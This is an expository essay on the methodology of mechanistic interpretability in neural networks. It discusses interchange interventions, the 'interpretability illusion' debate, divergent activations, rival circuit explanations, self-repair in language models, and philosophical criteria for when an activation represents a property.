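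They found similar directions for facts in a larger model, GPT2-XL. Swapping activations along a single direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the null-space part of the direction was removed, and replacing all the MLP's hidden activations had a negligible effect. Each such swap is also equivalent to a small permanent change to the MLP's output weights, which may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

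Makelov and colleagues want evidence beyond a direction's effect on the output before they call it faithful to the model's computation. They recommend looking for directions in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no signal from an earlier layer at the same word can bypass the intervention. To check their own residual-stream direction, they separately calculated which direction most influenced whether the name-copying heads attended to "Mary" or "John". The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and typically about 0.03 for random ones. The researchers also checked which components wrote to their original direction. Only the heads already known to signal the order of the names wrote different values for the two orders.

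### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that such directions are facts about how networks distribute information, and that a good method should find them.

They argue first that directions everyone accepts also fail the null-space test. In the three-unit network, removing the null-space part of the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, a swap from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even h₃ would count as an illusion. But the formula for swapping along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the output to exactly 5, although they say that rescaling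 would make the loss even larger.

This result doesn't show that the test works, because the diagonal direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The output of this tiny network depends on only one direction in the hidden space, and removing the null-space part turns both h₃ and the diagonal into that direction, so the test can't distinguish them. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the row space has 768 dimensions.

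Their point about the choice of axes is stronger. With rotated axes, the three-unit network's output is the sum of three contributions, x, −x and x. The diagonal direction supplies the first x. On ordinary runs the −x cancels it, but a swap changes the first x and leaves the −x as it was. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the axes can make the diagonal look like the normal route and h₃ look like part of the background. So in the toy network, calling the diagonal route abnormal depends on treating the individual units as the network's real parts. Makelov and colleagues reply that the equivalent rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream that bypasses it. Since attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, an explanation that mixed them would be more complicated and less principled.

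The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. The intervention changed 4.2 per cent of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything, given that the model gets about 92 per cent of the sentences right. They distrust the other measure because a swap that lowers a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50 per cent, although it hardly affects behaviour. But GPT-2's preferences here were usually much stronger. The average corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7 per cent would lower those odds to about 6 to 1. That is a considerable effect for one direction in one component, even if it rarely changes the answer.

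Their argument about the experiment with facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. To pass that test, a direction only has to make the model give the source's answer, and it would probably fail on any other pair. The experiment is therefore little evidence about DAS when researchers fit it to many examples and test it on new ones. It is still a reason not to use one successful edit to decide where a model stores a fact.

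The two groups still agree about most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4 per cent in the MLP. They also traced most of the signal to that layer's attention heads, as the earlier work had. They do not deny that a swap can send a signal along a path that normally has no net effect, and they describe well-supported examples of this as evidence of "latent causal structure".

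Whether the dormant path is part of the network's mechanism depends largely on what "mechanism" means. The path counts if a mechanism includes everything that could change the output under some intervention, but not if it includes only what produces the output on ordinary inputs. Premise 2 is about ordinary operation, so it needs the narrower meaning, and the swap along the MLP direction doesn't support it, whether or not "illusion" is the right name.

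The trained MLP might still contain two real signals about the order of the names that cancel each other out, in which case replacing the whole MLP would also have no effect. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they could find a suitable direction with random weights and because signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. Both arguments seem reasonable, but neither rules out cancellation in this particular MLP.

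### Activations that no input produces

In the three-unit example, the diagonal swap sets h₂ to a value it never has on an ordinary run. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an activation divergent if it falls outside the range the network naturally produces for the relevant kind of input. This includes both unusual individual values and unusual combinations of values.

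A geometrical argument suggests that divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose the ordinary activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen with any convex shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

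They also looked for divergence in three methods that researchers commonly use on language models:

- adding the average difference between two groups of activations;
- replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features;
- swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

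Grant and colleagues measured the divergence with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. The researchers stress that this does not make the methods invalid, because some divergence is harmless.

The ordinary swap of h₃ is a good example. With x = 1 and x′ = 5 it gives (1, 0, 5), a combination that no input produces, but the mismatch is in h₁, which the rest of the network ignores. More generally, let ψ be the computation that follows the intervention and X the set of activations of interest. A change v is in the behavioural null space if

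ψ(a + v) = ψ(a) for every a in X.

Such a change does not undermine a claim about ψ as a whole, but it can mislead researchers about what happens inside ψ, because it may alter intermediate steps before its effects disappear. Whether a divergence is harmless therefore depends on what the researchers are claiming.

### When an average difference activates a hidden unit

Grant and colleagues show the harmful case with a network that receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, from an earlier layer and computes

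u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

It classifies the input as A if the sum of the three units is above 0. Inputs of class A produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The first A activation gives a sum of 0.25 through u₁, and the second gives 0.5 through u₂. Both B activations give 0. The unit u₃ is 0 in all four cases.

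A common way to look for the "A direction" is to subtract the average B activation from the average A activation, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to either B activation changes the classification to A, so the intervention succeeds every time. But adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u₁ and u₂ are 0 and u₃ is 0.5. The network classifies this as A only because of u₃, which no ordinary input activates. When Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of ordinary A activations, u₃ returns to 0 and the network no longer classifies it as A.

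A hidden route may also have side effects that the experiment misses. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third class, C, and receives an extra number from the context. After the same intervention, it outputs A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the intervention, it never outputs C when the number is below 1. Researchers who tested only contexts where the number is below 0.75 would see a perfect result and have no reason to suspect that the intervention also made the network more likely to output C.

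### Training interventions to stay closer to normal

The remedy that Grant and colleagues tested is to penalize divergence while fitting the intervention. Suppose a swap is supposed to produce an activation for a plural subject in the present tense. They collect natural activations for inputs with those properties, average them, and add a penalty for the distance and the difference in direction between this average and the altered activation. The total loss is

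L = εL_CL + L_DAS,

where L_DAS measures the error in the output, L_CL is the new penalty and ε determines how much it counts.

They added the penalty to an existing Boundless DAS experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters. With small values of ε, the altered activations moved closer to natural ones and the IIA did not fall. So, at least in this experiment, the original method caused more divergence than necessary.

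They also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the dimensions the intervention is supposed to control, using a small classifier and artificial data with ten classes. Using the penalty alone instead of ordinary DAS reduced the earth mover's distance along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99 per cent with both methods. The penalty made more difference when they fitted the intervention to closely spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the other way round. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence was associated with lower IIA on the new classes and statistically accounted for 73 per cent of its variation. But these runs combined three training methods, which may have differed in other ways that also affected IIA.

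Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating hidden routes without eliminating it. The three-unit network shows why distance is only a rough guide. If x = 1 and x′ = 5, a natural activation with the new value would be (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), at a distance of 4 from that activation, and swapping the diagonal gives (3, 2, 1), at a distance of about 4.9. The distances are similar, but only the diagonal swap relies on a dormant unit.

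### Evidence about ordinary operation

An experimenter who wants to establish premise 2 should therefore report how far the altered activations are from natural ones and whether later layers respond to the difference. Requiring completely natural activations would be too strict, because researchers usually have to create some unnatural combinations to separate things that normally vary together. In the three-unit network, for example, the only single-direction swap that keeps activations natural uses (1, 0, 1)/√2. This swap replaces the entire activation, so it can't show which unit carries the signal.

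They also need evidence that the network depends on the state when nobody intervenes. A successful swap shows that the state is sufficient to change the output, but not that it is necessary for the usual one. Removing the state and checking whether the network fails is a test of necessity, but it can mislead in the same way as the swap. Removing the diagonal component in the three-unit network turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output falls to 0. The diagonal looks necessary, but only because removing it has activated h₂.

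Holding the suspected route at its normal value during the swap is more informative. With h₂ fixed at 0, the diagonal swap no longer has any effect, but the h₃ swap still works. In a language model, researchers may not know which route to hold fixed, but they can replace or disable whole components, as in the GPT-2 experiment. Negative results need careful interpretation, because backup components can take over when researchers disable the usual one.

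Finally, different kinds of intervention should agree. Two runs of DAS provide little independent support because both search for directions that change the output and may find the same shortcut. In GPT-2's residual stream, the DAS direction also matched the direction to which later heads were most sensitive. This is better evidence because the researchers calculated the second direction from the heads' attention, not from the model's answers.

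In the invented experiment with "key" and "keys", the researchers changed the verb in 96 of 100 cases by swapping along one direction. Suppose that direction is in an MLP. They could then replace all of that MLP's hidden activations with those from the prompt whose subject has the opposite number. If this also changed the verb in most cases, and later layers responded to the same direction on ordinary prompts, premise 2 would be well supported. If it changed the verb in only 5 cases, the most likely explanation would be that the model normally gets the subject's number to the verb by another route.

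## Different mechanisms that explain the same successful tests

Even if a swap changes the output as predicted, and researchers have good evidence that the network relies on the swapped state when nobody intervenes, they may still be wrong about the mechanism. Some other process inside the network could have produced the same results. Premise 3 rules out this possibility.

Two teams can give different accounts of an experiment without disagreeing, though. In the invented experiment with "key" and "keys", one team might describe a direction that carries the subject's number, while another describes the individual neurons that write to that direction. This is redescription, and both accounts could be correct. The model could also have redundancy, with two attention heads that each bring the subject's number to the verb when either would be enough. The serious problem for premise 3 is underdetermination,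 where the accounts conflict and the tests don't show which is true. One team might think the direction marks any plural subject, while another thinks it only separates "key" from "keys".

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests, to find out whether the tests identify a unique explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A full explanation names the logic gates that the network uses and the neurons that carry them out. Different combinations of gates can compute XOR, since "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer.

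In the where-then-what strategy, researchers first find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out which gate each of its neurons computes. The gates they assign have to be consistent with the neurons' activations on ordinary inputs. In the what-then-where strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables, using interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the test.

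Both strategies gave far too many answers. The XOR network contained 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The what-then-where search covered only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with an IIA of 100 per cent, including matches for both algorithms.

An even smaller network shows how one set of activations can support several interpretations. Let h₁ = A + B and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes XOR if it outputs "true" when h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5. The unit h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are true, so it appears to represent "A and B". The unit h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2, and two readings of it fit all four inputs. If we count both 1 and 2 as true, h₁ represents "A or B", and the output combines the two units into "A or B, but not both". If we count only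 1 as true, h₁ already represents XOR, and the output copies it.

An interchange intervention distinguishes the two readings. If we start with a base run in which both inputs are false and insert the value of h₁ from a run in which both are true, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0, and the network outputs "true". The "A or B" reading predicts this output, while the copying reading predicts "false". So interventions can rule out explanations that ordinary runs can't. They don't always rule out enough, though, since all 159 matches in the larger network had passed every interchange intervention.

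The theorem about alignment maps relied on elaborate recodings of a network's activations. Here the researchers only assigned gates to groups of neurons, so banning complicated maps would not solve the problem. Preferring simple explanations didn't leave just one either. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

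Méloux and colleagues say that most of these explanations are incompatible. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but they either give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second condition seems too strong, because a network could run one algorithm in two places. The totals therefore mix redundancy with underdetermination, and more than one of the 45,500 explanations may be true. Even so, anyone who stops looking after finding one explanation that passes may miss many others.

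When the researchers trained a single network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, at least up to four gates, but not nearly enough to leave only one. Networks that perform many tasks may still have fewer competing explanations for each task, because they have less spare capacity.

### The dispute over group multiplication

Such problems can remain even when people study a network carefully instead of counting everything that passes a test. Three teams studied the same kind of network in great detail and explained it in three different ways.

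The network multiplies permutations. A permutation rearranges a list, and the product of two permutations is the permutation you get by doing one after the other. The 120 permutations of five items form the group S₅. The network receives two of these permutations, passes them through one hidden layer, and gives a score to each of the 120 possible products.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with matrices. One can assign a matrix ρ(a) to every permutation a so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Mathematicians call this assignment a representation of the group, in a sense that has nothing to do with vehicles and content, and call it irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each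 candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹).

If c is the right answer, the matrices cancel out and leave the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. Adding hours on a clock works the same way. Each number of hours is a rotation, and turning the hand forward 9 hours, then forward 5, then back 2 returns it to where it started.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They argue that the network tracks cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a certain property. A typical coset contains all the permutations that move a particular item to a particular place.

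Suppose a neuron is responsible for whether the product moves item 5 to place 1. The permutation that acts first moves item 5 to some intermediate place, and the other permutation moves some place to place 1. The product has the property if these two places are the same. The neuron gets one number from each permutation:

| Intermediate place | Number from the permutation that acts first | Number from the other permutation |
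|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the places match, the numbers add up to 0. If the first permutation moves item 5 to place 2 but the second moves place 4 to place 1, the sum is −4. A non-zero sum means that the product doesn't move item 5 to place 1, so an active neuron raises the scores of the permutations that don't do so either. ReLU turns the −4 into 0, so the network also needs a neuron with the signs reversed. With neurons for all 25 combinations of item and place, the network can identify the product.

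Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one permutation reduced accuracy from almost 100 per cent to 0, but reversing the signs for both permutations had no effect, as expected if only the cancellation matters. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should let a single neuron detect both positive and negative sums. Accuracy reached 100 per cent, and the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

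They also argued that cosets explain most of the evidence that the networks use matrices. The networks' scores follow the trace formula closely, but a network that counts the cosets shared by the product and a candidate would produce the same correlation. Apart from the simple case of whether a permutation is even or odd, they found no evidence that the networks look up matrices or multiply them.

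Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains both patterns. For the most important four-dimensional representation of S₅, there are five evenly spaced vectors in the space on which the matrices act, and every matrix only swaps these vectors around. In the simpler case of S₄, the corresponding vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. The network has a neuron for every pair of vectors b and b′. If the inputs are x and y, and a is a fixed vector, the neuron's activation is, up to scale,

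ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

and its effect on the score of candidate z is this activation times −bᵀρ(z)b′. The matrices only rearrange the vectors, so one can relabel the pairs to simplify the activation to ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)] and the weight to −bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′. When z is the right answer, the matrix in the weight is the identity. The biggest penalties then fall on pairs in which b and b′ are the same vector, and those neurons have an activation of 0. For a wrong answer, some of the big penalties fall on active neurons.

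Chughtai and colleagues observed that each number a neuron receives is built from entries of ρ, and Stander and colleagues observed that it is the same for all permutations in a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties has the form given in their own account. For a single input to a single neuron, the two earlier accounts therefore described the same thing in different terms. But neither settled how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how the network carries out the multiplication step, and the coset account did not determine the output weights.

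The new account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional irreducible representations much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set for the more common one has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 vectors and needs 100.

### Proofs as a test of an explanation

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Running all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should make a shorter calculation possible. Each program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how much higher the right answer scores than the next best answer in the ideal network, and how much smaller that lead could be in the real network. If the lead is 5 and the real network could reduce it by at most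 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

The researchers trained 100 networks on S₅. Their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, and the calculation took about a third of the time of a full check. It gave no guarantee for roughly half the networks. Many of these departed from the explanation, for example because the vector *a* was not the same for every pair. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network.

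That result counts less against the coset account than it may seem to, because Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal explanation into a program, and they admit that their translation may have been too pessimistic. A more damaging finding came when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network in which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the account if they had failed, but their success supported it only weakly because at least one other mechanism would also have passed.

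All 100 networks, including those that Wu and colleagues cannot explain, also had both patterns that the earlier teams had found. The patterns are real, but finding them in a network is not enough to identify its mechanism.

### Heuristics and angles in addition

Researchers disagree in a similar way about how language models add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argued that models use many heuristics, which individual neurons carry out. One neuron might respond when the answer is in a certain range, and another when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that models place numbers on a helix and add them by combining angles, much as one adds hours on a clock.

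The two accounts explain 36 + 59 differently. On one, numbers are positions on a circle with a period of 10, so 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the other, one neuron promotes answers ending in 5, another promotes answers in the nineties, and together they select 95.

These accounts may be partly redescriptions of each other, since a neuron could detect answers that end in 5 by reading the angle. They conflict if the heuristics are separate associations between pairs of inputs and answers. One could test this by advancing the angle for one input by a tenth of a turn. If the model uses angles throughout, the last digit of the answer should increase by 1 for nearly every pair of numbers. If it uses separate associations, we have no reason to expect such a regular effect. Until such a test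 distinguishes them, both accounts support the claim that some state carries the last digit of the answer, but only one supports the claim that the model computes it by rotation.

### Why removing a component may show little

To rule out a rival explanation, researchers often remove a component and check whether the model still works. If it does, they conclude that the component did not matter. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that this conclusion is often wrong.

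One study measured the importance of each layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, using 1,209 prompts. The direct effect of a layer is what it adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, with everything else fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement also removes information that the later layers might need.

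The later layers were compensating. In one example, when the researchers disabled the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 started to contribute more, which is called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, and these lowered it less after the intervention. When a middle layer was removed, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss, so removing a layer that normally adds 2 points might lower the score by only 0.6 points.

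In a toy model, let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. If u is 3, then x is 3, f is 0 and y is 3. If someone sets x to 0, f becomes 3 and y is still 3. The total effect of this intervention is zero, although x produced the whole output before it.

McGrath and colleagues do not settle what causes self-repair. One suspected cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so could train it to keep backups, but the developers of this model had not used it.

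Self-repair can lead a researcher to reject a correct claim because removing the state had little effect, or to mistake a backup for the usual mechanism. It could also lower the IIA of a correct hypothesis. Interchange interventions take their replacement values from real runs, and so did these experiments, yet the later layers still responded. To find the component the model normally uses, researchers need to measure direct effects in the intact model and see what changes elsewhere after they remove a component.

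### Different circuits for common and rare words

Redundancy also complicates automated searches for circuits. If several connections can do the same job, the search may keep one of them on one set of inputs and a different one on another. The resulting circuits look like different mechanisms, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they are.

The study used a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and should then output the target word. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare. The study divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control group that mixed all four. It ran three circuit searches for each group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The search removed a connection whenever replacing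 its signal with one from a scrambled prompt barely changed the output.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Transfer measures how much the connections that the search found for only one group help with other groups' words, when added to the connections common to all groups. A transfer of 100 per cent means that they help as much with other groups' words as with their own group's.

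| Model size (parameters) | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands differed slightly more than circuits from the same band. But two searches on the same band gave very different circuits, especially in the largest model, and only 1 or 2 per cent of the band-specific connections turned up in all three searches. The connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five bands recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The attention heads known to carry out copying were mostly in the part that all the circuits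 shared.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorized table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, they confirmed separately that copying relied on attention heads and answering from the table relied on MLPs. The same analysis gave a transfer of about −6 per cent, so it can detect different mechanisms.

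The researchers also swapped activations between frequency bands, and IIA was at least 94 per cent in the four larger models. However, they replaced the whole residual stream at the last word, and they report the layer where this worked best, which was layer 11 of 12 in one model and layer 23 of 24 in another. By that point in the network, a model may already have found the word to copy. The swap shows that the answer has a similar form for common and rare words, but a model could have computed it differently for each. The transfer results and the experiment with two rules are better evidence of a shared mechanism.

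They repeated part of the study, but not the interchange interventions, on a task close to the invented experiment. In this task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a noun that is plural when the subject is singular, or the reverse. Circuits differed again, and transfer between bands of subject nouns was 94 to 99 per cent. One of the five models had a small but statistically significant advantage on the band used for the search.

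These results concern connections between whole attention heads and MLPs, so they can't rule out specialization within a component. They also don't show whether a model contains several complete copying routes or one route with many optional connections. Researchers would have to disable several circuits together to tell which. Either way, two different circuit diagrams are not enough to show that there are two mechanisms.

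### When a rival defeats the representational claim

A claim that a state represents something is narrower than a claim about a whole mechanism, so it can still be justified when the mechanism is uncertain. This depends on whether every mechanism that passes the tests includes the same state in the same role. Copying is a favourable case because nearly all of the 75 circuits share certain heads, even though the circuits differ in thousands of connections. A claim about those heads does not depend on which circuit is right.

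For group multiplication, some claims about what the network represents are safer than others. The claim that a neuron typically receives a number that depends on where a permutation moves one item is fairly safe, because both the coset account and the later account of Wu and colleagues imply it. Only the account that Chughtai and colleagues proposed implies that the hidden layer contains a matrix for the product, so that claim is not safe. In XOR networks, the rival explanations agree about the inputs and the answer, but an intermediate state that carries "A or B" on one explanation may carry "A without B" on another, so a claim about the intermediate state could easily be wrong.

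Redundancy is usually less of a threat to the claim that a network represents something. If two attention heads both bring the subject's number to the verb, each may represent it, and researchers would be wrong only if they said that one of them was the model's sole record of number. Self-repair, in which a backup takes over when another component fails, is similar, but a backup that is inactive on ordinary runs cannot support a claim about how the model normally represents number.

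The claim is false if the network uses a rival mechanism that has no state with the proposed role. For example, the language-model state that behaved like a record of entailment turned out to consist of two records of which words were present. The claim about "key" and "keys" would likewise be false if the model used the look-up mechanism. Further interventions can settle which mechanism a model uses. Disputes about content are harder to settle, because people can agree on the entire mechanism and still disagree about what a state represents.

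Researchers can't rule out every conceivable rival, and the mere possibility of an unspecified one is not a good reason to reject a claim. But the XOR networks show that many specific rivals can exist, so researchers should at least look for the obvious ones and choose tests where those rivals predict different results. In the invented experiment, they could take the direction's value from "The dogs near the door" and insert it into "The key to the cabinet". If the direction marks plural subjects in general, the model should switch to "are". If it only separates "key" from "keys", there is no reason to expect the switch. Success with many different nouns would rule out the look-up mechanism, while success only with nouns for objects would suggest that the model has a separate marker for animals.

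## What a state must do to represent something

Suppose the swap works with "dogs", "men" and fifty other nouns, and the researchers have good evidence that the model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes. They then know that the direction has a high value when the subject is plural, and that a high value makes later layers favour "are". Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the direction represents anything. Premise 4 covers the step from playing this role to representing. More swaps can't establish that premise, because it depends on what representing is.

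### A thermostat passes the same test

An old thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room gets colder. When the strip bends far enough, it closes a contact, which switches a relay and turns on the boiler. Suppose the room is at 23 degrees and the boiler is off. If we bend the strip into the shape it has at 12 degrees, the boiler comes on. This is an interchange intervention, and it works every time. It works equally well if we leave the strip alone and hold the relay in the position it has at 12 degrees.

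Some people would say that the strip represents the temperature. Saying this of the relay, which only passes a signal on, is much odder, but the swap doesn't distinguish between them. If a successful swap were enough, "represents" would mean little more than "has an effect". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who complains that the representational theory of mind is turning into an "utterly vacuous" "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Machine learning researchers often use the word in this weak sense, calling any activation between input and output a representation.

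A representation has a vehicle, which does the causal work, and a content, which is what it represents. Interventions act only on the vehicle, by replacing some numbers with others. A researcher who says that this changes the network's representation of the subject from singular to plural is attributing a content to those numbers. A paper map and a phone can carry the same content in different vehicles, and one vehicle can carry several contents at once. A single activation has no content by itself. A value of 3.2 along some direction is informative only because other inputs give other values, so the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across the task.

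### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns them into experimental tests. A pattern of activations represents a property if

- it carries information about the property;
- the network uses that information to perform its task;
- an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

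Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition, though she thinks experimenters can treat them as a rough definition.

The test for information is a probe. Let Z be the property, such as the subject's number, and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activation and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. A probe's expected loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits therefore shows that the activation carries at least 0.9 bits about number.

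The test for use is an ablation, an intervention that reduces the information and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse. The difficulty is that researchers have to reduce the information in whatever form later layers use, and they don't know that form. Harding therefore lets probes stand in for the later layers. For every successful probe g that could plausibly resemble what those layers do, the ablation a must make the probe less certain:

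H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

For example, a probe that assigns "singular" a probability of 99 per cent has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one that assigns each answer 50 per cent has an entropy of 1 bit. Deciding which probes are plausible stand-ins is much like deciding which alignment maps to allow. Harding suggests linear probes and the smallest probes that succeed, but considers the general question open.

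The ablation must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. In one of Harding's examples, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly assigns "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Researchers reduce the information about grammatical number, and BERT then assigns the two verbs about equal probability, as they predicted. But the intervention also scrambled the information about the sentence's grammatical structure. That could explain the result too, because the verb depends on which noun is the subject.

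Finally, the output must get worse in the expected way. Suppose the model gave "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it gives each 50 per cent after the ablation, this supports the claim about number. If it instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its performance may be worse, but it still prefers the singular.

Existing methods only approximate such an ablation. In one of them, researchers train a linear probe, remove the directions it uses, train another probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Non-linear probes can still recover the property afterwards, and the method erases information where a reduction would do, so it can easily disturb other properties. Harding proposes changing the activation in small steps that lower

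(error of the probe for Z) + Σ λ_Y (change in the prediction of the probe for Y),

where the sum covers the other properties Y that researchers want to protect, and λ_Y sets how much each one counts. The target for Z can be "singular", "plural" or complete uncertainty.

### Misrepresentation

A state misrepresents a subject's grammatical number when it generally carries information about number but has the wrong value in a particular case, so that later layers process a singular subject as if it were plural. A state that carries no information about number doesn't misrepresent it, because it doesn't represent number at all. Misrepresentation matters because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes.

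Harding's test for misrepresentation starts from a mistake that the network makes without any intervention. What Harding calls a *correct* intervention then pushes the probes' predictions towards the true answer, again without disturbing other properties. If the output improves in the expected way, the state was misrepresenting the property. Suppose BERT has been trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical and rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it is treating "waltzes" as a verb. Changing the activation so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should then make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. If it makes no difference, misrepresentation at that state doesn't explain the mistake.

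### Which criteria the swap meets

In the invented experiment, the researchers changed the verb in 96 of 100 cases by swapping the value along one direction. This is good evidence that the direction carries information about grammatical number within the "key" prompts, even though nobody trained a probe. The inserted values came from ordinary runs, so swapping them could not have changed the verb if singular and plural subjects had produced the same values.

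The swap supports the second criterion only as strongly as the evidence supports premise 2. The direction in GPT-2's MLP also carried information and had an effect when researchers changed it, but replacing all the MLP's hidden activations suggested that the model didn't rely on it. An ablation would help, as long as it didn't activate an unused route and no backup took over. Harding recognizes both risks and suggests checking how the intervention changes the predictions one can read from the next layer, as well as the final output.

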